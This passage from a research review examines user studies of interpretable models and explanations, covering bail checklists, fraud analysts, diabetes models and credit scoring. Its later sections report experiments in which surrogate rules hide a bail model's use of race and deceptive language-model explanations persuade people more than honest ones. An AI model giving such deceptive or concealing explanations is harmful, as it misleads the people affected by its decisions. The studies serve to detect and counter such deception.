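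The charts showed between 1 and 19 features. The team estimated the effect of this number using a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between listings. The estimated effect on the log-odds of a correct choice was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06, so there was no evidence that showing fewer features helped. But if the estimate is for one extra feature, the interval is wide enough that going from 1 to 19 features could change a 50% chance of a correct choice to anything from 37% to 75%.

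This doesn't contradict the finding that people simulate a two-feature model better. In the apartment study, people with the small glass-box model saw a complete formula and had to calculate its output. Here, a chart with three bars could come from a model with 19 features, and nobody had to calculate anything. Choosing the better model also requires knowing what ought to affect prices, while people can simulate a model if they know what affects its output. Dinu and colleagues accept the apartment result but question whether ease of simulation is a good stand-in for interpretability in general.

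### Data scientists reading an additive model

Crowd workers may do badly at this because they know little about models. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who build models for a living. They watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work through a dataset, then surveyed 197 more people with machine-learning experience. Some used a glass-box additive model, and the rest used SHAP charts of a black-box model made of many decision trees. Both models used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and they were about equally accurate.

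Like the bike-rental model, this additive model has one graph per feature. The graph's height at a person's value is the number of points added to or subtracted from their score. In an invented example, everyone starts at −1.0, and one person gets 0.8 for their age, 0.5 for their education and −0.2 for their working hours. The total is 0.1, which the final step of logistic regression converts to a probability of 52%. Unlike a single weight, a graph can bend or jump, so the points for age can rise until 50 and then fall. The graph shows exactly how the model uses age, but not whether that use is appropriate.

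Kaur and colleagues planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This made the predictions spike at 38. The 11 data scientists then answered questions that pointed them to each problem:

| Problem | Noticed by |
| --- | --- |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
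| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Predictions spike at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two features contain the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| The bands for working hours are arbitrary | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees appear under three different names | 1 of 11 |

The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem. Even so, people noticed an average of only 2.5 of the six problems, while rating their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant who saw the spike at 38 wasn't sure of the reason for it but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it".

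In the survey, about half of the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they weren't significantly more likely to mention a suspicion, and they didn't rate the model as significantly less ready to deploy. Across all groups, about two thirds thought it was ready. At most 6% could accurately explain what the scores on any of the charts meant, and about half got them completely wrong.

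People did read the glass-box additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, with more confidence and less mental effort. They were also more sceptical of the model than people with SHAP were when the names were rearranged. This is some of the better evidence that a glass box is easier to read than an explained black box, although the questions were about reading charts, such as naming the third most important feature.

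Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists trust these tools too much. Their results support this, but everyone in the study used a tool, so we can't tell whether the charts made people less critical or people would have missed the same problems anyway. In an exploratory analysis, people with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

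### Explanations added little to a bare prediction

Most people who use a model's advice only have to decide one case at a time. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) asked 559 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate the risk that defendants would commit another crime before trial. Each person rated 30 real defendants from 0 to 10. One group saw only the defendant's details, another also saw a black-box model's risk score, and four saw the score with an explanation.

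The study scores each answer as 1 minus the squared error. Someone who gives a risk of 7 out of 10 gets 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the defendant reoffends and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if not. Always answering 5 would get 0.75. The model averaged 0.80. People who didn't see the model's risk score averaged about 0.71, by a rough calculation from the published figures, so they would have done better by answering 5 every time. People who saw the risk score without an explanation averaged 0.76, and the four groups with explanations averaged 0.74 to 0.76. None of the explanations significantly improved on the risk score alone.

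Shorter explanations didn't help either. People who saw a full list of the features that raised or lowered the risk closed 54% of the gap between unaided people and the model. Those who saw only the most influential feature in each direction closed 47%, and those with no explanation closed 56%.

The one exception was a group who saw three varied examples of changes to the defendant's details that would have flipped the model's prediction. When the model was wrong, they did better than people who saw only its score (p < 0.05). Ibrahim and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation, so one result at this level could easily be chance. The test is worth repeating, because explanations can help most by letting people catch the model's mistakes.

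Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found much the same with rules from Anchors. They asked 300 crowd workers to predict either people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. The model's prediction made people more accurate on incomes, and adding a rule made no significant further difference (p = 0.28). Neither the prediction nor the rule helped with the defendants. With 50 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw the model's predictions were more accurate than the model, and 10 of those 14 were shown no explanation.

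Alufaisan and colleagues note that without the group that saw only predictions, they might have credited the explanations with the whole improvement on the income data. An earlier trial found that a model's predictions and explanations together helped five anaesthesiologists anticipate dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery, but it never showed them the predictions alone, so it couldn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

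### Testing explanations on working fraud analysts

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, object that most of this research relies on unrealistic tasks such as forward simulation and guessing house prices, on convenient stand-ins for real users, or on people's ratings of explanations. They name the apartment study as an example of unrealistic tasks and the school and housing study as an example of stand-ins. According to reviews cited by Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, only about 5% of evaluations test real users on their real task.

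Some researchers now use AI models in place of human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) gave such models two decision tasks from an earlier experiment with people. On one task, the models did so well without advice that advice could do little to improve their results, which made them a poor match for the original participants.

The objection is weaker against studies that only claim to measure simulation. If lay people struggle to work out a price from eight visible weights, the result still holds for lay people, whatever their jobs. The objection is stronger when someone infers from simulation scores that a display will improve decisions at work.

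Amarasinghe and colleagues tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real transactions from an online merchant. A random forest scored each transaction, and the analysts mostly saw those with intermediate scores. They could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. An earlier experiment with the same analysts had found that explanations increased accuracy, but half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the actual review queue. It also counted every mistake equally.

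The new experiment used the real fraud rate and measured the share of possible revenue that the merchant lost through wrong decisions. Declining a genuine $100 purchase counted as an $80 loss, because some customers pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase counted as a $300 loss, which includes penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. The analysts judged 500 transactions in each condition:

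| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Score explained by TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Score explained by TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| Score explained by LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Score with random features highlighted | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Score with irrelevant features highlighted | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

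(TreeSHAP is a version of SHAP for models made of trees, and TreeInterpreter is a similar method. The irrelevant features included the last two digits of the customer's IP address.)

The risk score made the analysts much faster, but the explanations reversed part of that gain without improving their decisions. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter each added about 15 seconds per transaction. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often when they saw one of the three real explanations. Researchers who relied on ratings would have counted the explanations as a success. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly argues for measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

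A study of three people can't tell us much about fraud analysts in general, although these three were all the analysts available for the job. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent transactions, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect on revenue in either direction. The analysts also saw the conditions in stages, and TreeSHAP was the first type of explanation they saw, so part of the slowdown may have come from getting used to a new display. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the end.

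### Professionals with a simple or a complex algorithm

The fraud experiment tested explanations of a black box, so it doesn't show whether a simple model would have served the analysts better. A field experiment at a fashion company comes closer to testing that. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, studied employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. The employees received recommendations from two algorithms, which Brown describes in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. One was a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. The other was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

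The employees accepted more recommendations from the complex model and made better decisions with it. With the simple model, stores ran out of stock more often and sold less. The two models performed about equally well, so DeStefano and colleagues attribute the difference to employees overruling good advice. From interviews with 14 people at the company, they concluded that when the simple model made a surprising recommendation, employees made up a story about what had gone wrong and rejected the recommendation. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting.

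This is almost the reverse of what happened with the strangest apartments, where people who could see the formula corrected the model too little. In both cases, seeing how the model worked didn't help people tell good advice from bad. The results may differ because the employees knew their stores and had their own ideas about what would sell, while the crowd workers had little knowledge to check the formula against.

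However, the algorithms differed in more than how easy they were to understand. The employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the complex model, and Brown reports that the researchers think employees accepted it because of the combination of this and its opacity. A fairer test would give both algorithms the same endorsement, or show and hide the workings of a single algorithm.

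More recent trials with professionals have mostly tested explanations of neural networks. Kraft and colleagues asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark brief disturbances in overnight recordings. Their "white box" was a deep network with post-hoc explanations and confidence scores, so it wasn't a glass box in the sense used here. When the scorers used it to check their work afterwards, their median performance was about 30% better than with the unexplained network, but the checking took extra time. This result is more encouraging than that of the fraud experiment. The scorers could judge the highlighted part of a recording for themselves, like the radiologists who did better with highlighted X-rays. With only eight people, it isn't clear whether the explanations or the confidence scores made the difference.

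*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found no such benefit when people judged whether tutors had praised students well. Neither written explanations nor highlighted text significantly improved performance, and both took extra time. Experienced tutors often overruled correct advice from the AI, while people with no tutoring experience followed it more consistently and gained more from it. This suggests that expertise doesn't guarantee that people will use a model well, although these tutors were working on text with a language model, which is very different from a short formula for tabular data.

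### Short rules as decision aids

A simple model could also improve decisions without anyone scrutinising it, if people just apply it the same way every time. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, built a checklist for judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial or require bail. It predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date:

| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
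| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases anyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 40-year-old who has missed two court dates gets 2 + 8 = 10 and is released, while a 23-year-old who has missed one gets 6 + 6 = 12 and has to post bail.

The team built the checklist by fitting a logistic regression, scaling the weights so that the largest was 10, and rounding them. For such rules in other domains, the team first selects a few features with a standard statistical procedure.

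In records of 165,000 cases, judges released 69% of defendants, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that a two-feature checklist would have released 84%, with 13.6% missing a court date. That would halve the number of people who had to post bail. A random forest with 64 features did almost no better than the checklist.

Much of the improvement probably comes from consistency. Some judges released over 90% of defendants and others about half, though they saw a similar mix of cases. Judges released young defendants who had missed four or more court dates about as often as older ones who had missed only one.

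These are estimates, because the records don't show what would have happened if a judge had decided differently. A judge may also have noticed something about a defendant that isn't in the data. To test how much this could matter, the team assumed a hidden trait that doubles the odds of release and doubles or halves the odds of missing court. The estimates typically changed by only half a percentage point.

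Jung and colleagues also offer a reason why rough rules can do so well. They treat simplification as adding random noise to a better model's scores and show that, if the scores and the noise are normally distributed,

AUC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each class. If the full model has an AUC of 0.90 and γ is 0.5, the simple rule still reaches 0.85. Across 22 other datasets, rules with at most five features and whole-number weights from −3 to 3 had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for random forests using every feature. So simple rules don't always match black boxes as closely as the bail checklist did.

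A random forest would be just as consistent if judges always followed it, but a judge can apply the checklist without a computer. Jung and colleagues expect this to make people more likely to adopt such rules and keep using them, but they didn't observe anyone using one. If judges treated the checklist as the fashion company's employees treated the three-week average, they would lose much of its benefit.

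Bail decisions in Texas show a similar need for consistency. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied over 22,000 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County. Magistrates ruled the same way as in their own similar earlier cases 76% of the time, but agreed with one another on similar cases only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

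For 17 of the magistrates, a decision tree with at most five levels matched at least 85% of their decisions. But magistrates refused to release people without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so always predicting a refusal would have done well too. The 85% figure also leaves out decisions that none of the good small trees could predict, which made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate.

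Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of those unpredictable decisions by hand. Every one they checked involved an error in the records, charges in another county, or some detail of the case that the data didn't include. A judge using a checklist would need to be free to depart from it in cases like these, without doing so every time its answer seemed surprising.

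## Readable explanations that mislead

A judge who uses the bail checklist sees exactly how it reaches its recommendation, because the checklist is the whole model. In other cases, people see only a short account of the model, which can mislead them even if it is very readable. They may infer more than the account contains, or believe it because of its form, for instance because it looks like a reason. The person who made the account may also have meant to deceive them.

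### Reading too much into a true explanation

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression with seven features, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree that used three. Both models predicted the risk of diabetes from facts such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI). Because both were glass boxes, the researchers could make sure every explanation was faithful, so any false beliefs had to come from how people read the explanations.

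Each participant saw four explanations:

- the model itself, as a formula with its weights or as a tree diagram
- a chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a map of how one patient's prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would alter one patient's prediction

The team presented each one as coming from a different model for a different disease, so that people wouldn't combine what they had learned.

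For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. With the map for the decision tree, one statement was that raising the patient's glucose to 135 and BMI to 36 would move them from low risk to high risk. Anyone could check this by finding that point on the map. The other was that glucose and BMI had influenced this patient's result more than any other features. This can't be inferred from the map, because it shows only two features, which the researchers had picked at random from the ones the model uses.

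| Explanation | Judged the checkable statement correctly | Recognized that the other was impossible to infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The paper shows three of the figures in the last column only in a chart, so these are estimates from its regression results.)

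Random guessing would get a third of the statements in the last column right, and people did worse than that with three of the four explanations. They could barely tell when "cannot infer" was the correct answer. By the same estimates, they chose it for about 28% of the statements where it was correct and 19% of those where it wasn't.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most likely to mislead them. The map and the importance chart fit this conclusion, because people understood them best, rated them easiest and over-interpreted them most. The full model fits less well, because people understood it worst but were not significantly better at recognizing its limits than those of the map or the chart. The pattern therefore depends mainly on the counterfactual, and four explanations with different statements are too few to establish a general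 rule. The pattern also didn't hold for individuals, since people who understood the explanations better were no more likely to over-interpret them.

Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 72 for the checkable statements and 67 for the statements that nobody could infer, even though they got most of the latter wrong. For the checkable statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. For the others, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". This difference was significant for the importance chart and the full model, but not for the map or the counterfactual. It may exist partly because people who feel unsure are more inclined to choose "cannot infer".

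Some of the wrong answers may also have come from general knowledge. One statement about the importance chart was that a higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart shows how much each feature matters but not in which direction. Many people know that weight and age raise the risk of diabetes, though, and a reasonably accurate model would probably reflect this. Someone who answered "true" may have been right about the model and wrong only in thinking that the chart showed it. Reading general knowledge into a chart is more dangerous when the model departs from common sense, like the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk.

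*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) looked more closely at how people make these mistakes by interviewing nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Four of them misread a SHAP chart by taking the sign and size of a feature's contribution to show how changing that feature would affect the score. One reasoned that the features with negative contributions must be too low and needed to go up. By that reasoning, the invented loan applicant from the start, whose debt contributed −20 to the score, should take on more debt to raise the score.

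All nine also misread charts that showed how an applicant's score would change as one feature varied. They assumed that the feature with the steepest or most striking curve had contributed most to the current score. In the invented bank example, each extra $1,000 of debt lowers an applicant's score by two points, so the line for debt is steep. But if an applicant owes exactly the average of $20,000, debt contributes nothing to the gap between their score and the average score.

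The interviewees made up plausible assumptions about how the chart worked and used them to get an answer. They rarely concluded that the answer was missing.

### Are short rules more believable?

People can also understand an explanation correctly and still find it more or less convincing than it deserves. Designers often keep rules short in the hope that people will accept them more easily, an assumption Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) questioned in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. They distinguish a rule's comprehensibility (whether people can apply it without mistakes) from its plausibility (whether people accept it as an explanation).

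In the study's five experiments, 390 people on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing site, made nearly 3,000 judgments. In the first experiment, people compared a shorter and a longer rule and said which was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. In most pairs, the two rules covered about the same number of cases and were about equally accurate, but participants didn't see these figures.

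| Topic | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation between length and plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (p = 0.23) |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 (p = 0.002) |
| Movie ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (p = 0.84) |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 (p < 0.001) |

(The correlation is Kendall's tau, which is positive here when people favour longer rules.)

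People didn't prefer short rules on any of the four topics, and on two they leaned towards longer ones. The evidence on the mushroom topic is weaker than its p-value suggests, because the analysis treated all 250 judgments as independent even though they covered only ten pairs of rules. A few long rules that happened to sound convincing could have produced the whole effect.

Fürnkranz and colleagues relate the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated with a description of an imaginary woman named Linda. She studied philosophy, cares deeply about social justice and has joined anti-nuclear protests. When asked which is more probable, 85% of people chose "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" over "Linda is a bank teller." But the first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.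 The usual explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, and the extra detail makes the description sound more like Linda.

Preferring a longer rule isn't necessarily the same mistake. Adding a condition to the "if" part of a rule can't make it apply to more mushrooms, but it may well make the rule right more often about those it still covers. The preference would be an error only if people knew the two rules were equally accurate, and these participants didn't.

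Some people may also have misunderstood the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party usually means everyone in either group, not only people in both. A second experiment therefore screened out people who didn't know that every condition in a rule had to hold. The preference for longer rules then disappeared for cities (−0.03) but not for mushrooms (0.28). But 31% and 44% of people failed the new screening, compared with 11% and 13% before, so those who remained may have differed in other ways.

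A third experiment showed people how often each movie rule was right and how many movies it covered. People favoured rules that were right more often (0.24, p < 0.001), but the number of movies made no significant difference. In one pair, the short rule was right about 518 of the 995 movies it covered (52%), and the longer rule was right about 29 of 55 (53%). The longer rule's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 40% to 66% because it covered so few movies, so its one-point lead is almost no evidence that it is more accurate. Long rules can fit the data more closely but tend to cover fewer cases, so people who ignore the number of cases will often trust them too much.

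In 2007, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reported what looks like the opposite preference. In experiments about aliens with unfamiliar diseases, people preferred to explain two symptoms by one disease rather than two. They needed disproportionately strong evidence before they favoured the two-disease explanation.

The two findings are compatible because Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes in an explanation, while Fürnkranz and colleagues measured it by the number of conditions in a rule. A doctor who attributes five symptoms to one infection gives an explanation with a single cause and five pieces of evidence. People may well like both. If so, cutting a rule to one condition makes it quicker to read but less convincing.

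Familiarity with the subject may matter too. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. In a 2011 study of 100 students, the students found larger models more comprehensible on a subject they knew well, but preferred smaller ones for data about contact lenses, which they knew less about.

### Explanations with nothing in them

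An explanation can also convince people without containing any reasons. Suppose a bank tells an applicant, "We refused your loan because our model recommended refusing it." The applicant still doesn't know why the model recommended that. Researchers call such explanations placebic, after placebo pills.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, found that placebic explanations may earn about as much trust as real ones. They tested a prototype that recommends food with only 30 people in three groups, who saw real explanations, placebic ones or none, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

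*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment that measured learning as well as opinions. Its 189 participants chose the ages at which retirees should start claiming US Social Security to receive the most money. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. A third of the participants also got an explanation they could use on later cases, a third got an explanation with no new information, and the rest got no explanation. Everyone then worked through ten new cases without help.

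People who received useful explanations made smaller errors than people who received empty ones (p = 0.003), and earned larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. Empty explanations were no better than none. Yet people found the empty explanations as satisfying as the useful ones so, as with the fraud analysts, ratings were a poor guide to whether explanations helped.

Bad explanations don't always make people trust a model more. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest with the help of an AI's prediction. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful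 explanations than when it gave none. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations never increased people's reported trust, and that no explanation made them trust a very inaccurate classifier.

These results differ partly because some bad explanations are easier to notice than others. Anyone can see that a highlighted patch of background has nothing to do with the animal in a photo. Someone who gets a food recommendation can't easily check whether it is good, so an empty reason for it is harder to recognize.

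The form of an explanation can also affect readers differently depending on their experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people abandoned their own answer for an AI's. When given written explanations, people with no AI experience switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience distinguished better between the two when given text, switching in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. With bar charts, however, they switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%).

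### Hiding what a biased model uses

Of these studies, only the one on Eurovision involved an explanation designed to conceal something. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) also designed such explanations, to find out whether they would work. They first asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether they had missed earlier court dates.

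Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that instead used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. It predicted with 83% accuracy whether released defendants would flee or commit another crime. They also produced three surrogates, each a readable set of rules that imitated the model. The surrogates mentioned different combinations of the four facts, but each made the same prediction as the model for at least 97% of defendants.

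In Rudin's rearrest example, a surrogate could use race to imitate a model that didn't. Here the reverse happened, with other features standing in for race. If two features always rise and fall together, a surrogate that uses one can perfectly match a model that uses the other.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the surrogates, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

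| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Surrogate | No | No | 70% |
| Surrogate | No | Yes | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so 9.1% probably means one person in 11. The gap between 9.1% and 70% is still unlikely to be due to chance (p below 0.01 by a rough calculation), but the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be. The students' written reasons support the same reading, since most were based on whether race and gender appeared.

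The "black box" in this experiment was itself a readable set of rules, which only the first group saw. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed it this way so they could ask people what they thought of the real model. The experiment is therefore also a small test of a glass box against misleading surrogates, and nearly all the students who saw the glass box rejected it.

But the students may have been too quick to trust rules that don't mention race. The surrogate they trusted most agreed with the biased model on 98.2% of defendants. If a court adopted that surrogate as its model, the displayed rules would accurately describe how it made decisions, but almost every defendant would get the same result as before. To find this kind of bias, someone would have to compare the model's decisions across racial groups, not just read its list of features.

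### Deceptive explanations from language models

More recent experiments on deception have mostly used text from language models. They show that false reasons can be persuasive, but they don't test models of tabular data. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,192 people judged information such as news headlines with an AI's help. The AI's false labels were more persuasive with an explanation than without one, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones.

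One possible reason is that a deceiver can choose whatever argument sounds best, while an honest explanation has to fit the facts. Someone building a surrogate for tabular data has less freedom, because the surrogate has to imitate the model's outputs as well as sound acceptable. The bail experiment shows that this constraint may offer little protection when the data contain many related features.

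*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations can mislead people even when nobody intends them to. People accepted more of a language model's answers when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, and many of the extra answers they accepted were wrong. The paper measures false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person accepts as correct, so someone who accepts 20 answers, 5 of them wrong, has a false trust rate of 25%.

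### Is simplicity to blame?

The bail experiment gives little reason to think that readability itself creates false trust. All four groups saw readable rules, but students distrusted the model in two groups and mostly trusted it in the other two, depending on which features they saw. None of these studies varied only the length of a deceptive explanation, so they can't show whether shorter ones deceive better. The results on mushrooms and cities suggest that a few extra conditions might even make a false explanation more convincing.

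Simplicity makes omissions easier to excuse. A dishonest bank could reduce a 42-feature model to seven features, make sure the embarrassing ones were among the 35 it dropped, and appear only to be keeping things short.

A true glass box doesn't have this problem, because the published formula makes the decisions. Applicants still need some assurance that the published formula is the one in use, but if it is simple, they can check their own case. If the invented bank, which lends at a score of zero or more, refuses someone with a score of 10, something is wrong. A mismatch with a surrogate wouldn't show that, because even one built in good faith sometimes disagrees with the model.

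People can still misread a faithful display, as they did with every explanation in the diabetes study. A dishonest designer could exploit this without showing anything false. The map of glucose and BMI was accurate, but most people who saw it couldn't tell that it didn't show how much the other features mattered. A bank could publish an equally accurate map of income and debt for a model that also uses the applicant's neighbourhood. Publishing the whole model would prevent this only for readers who can follow it, and people did worst on the checkable statements when they saw the full model.

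### Remedies and how well they work

A warning is the most obvious remedy, but it wasn't enough in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study. They told all participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, yet up to 88% of a group trusted the biased model. Because everyone got the warning, the study can't show whether it had any effect.

A more specific approach is to list what an explanation leaves out. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, doubted that this would work, because any explanation leaves out so much that a full list would overwhelm people. They proposed adding a second explanation, chosen to answer the questions that people wrongly try to answer with the first. For example, someone at risk of a heart attack might receive a counterfactual explanation with advice to lower their blood pressure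 and exercise more. They may then assume that these are the main causes of the prediction, so the display should also include a chart showing that cholesterol contributed most. The researchers left testing to later work.

*Explanation Navigator* tested both ideas on 316 people, using the neural network for credit limits. In the interviews, showing several explanations together hadn't reliably corrected people's mistakes. Some thought the second chart confirmed their misreading of the first. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that answers questions about an explanation. When someone asks for something the explanation can't show, the chatbot tells them so and explains why. A fuller version then shows them an explanation that does answer the question.

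Participants practised on two applicants, with one of the two chatbots or with the explanation alone. Then they answered questions about two new applicants without any chatbot. These are the shares of unanswerable questions that they recognized:

| Help during practice | SHAP chart | Curves for each feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
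| Chatbot that also shows another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

All of the improvements were significant. People who used the fuller chatbot also did about 13 percentage points better on questions that the explanation could answer, so they hadn't just learned to say "cannot tell" more often. This is the best evidence so far that people can learn to recognize an explanation's limits, and that a good warning should be specific and lead people to the missing answer.

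The method's practicality is less clear. People spent six to seven minutes with the chatbot on average, and they had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant. They took the test straight afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit lasts. Even with the fuller version, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The study also had no group that saw a second explanation without hearing about the limits of the first, so only the nine interviews suggest that a second explanation alone wouldn't be enough.

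The evidence for other remedies is weaker. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students explore the biased model through different explanations, including ones organized by race and gender, and only one trusted it. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and the tool could show how race affected the model's predictions only because its maker allowed it. For language models, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found the least false trust when people saw arguments both for and against an answer. The experiment had 25 people per condition, and nobody seems to have tested this approach with a short formula or rule set.

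Most of these remedies assume that the company providing the explanation is honest. The credit chatbot, for example, relies on notes that its developers wrote about the limits of each kind of chart. A company that wanted to hide its use of race could leave that out of the notes too. Someone outside the company would have to read the model itself or test it on their own cases to catch this.
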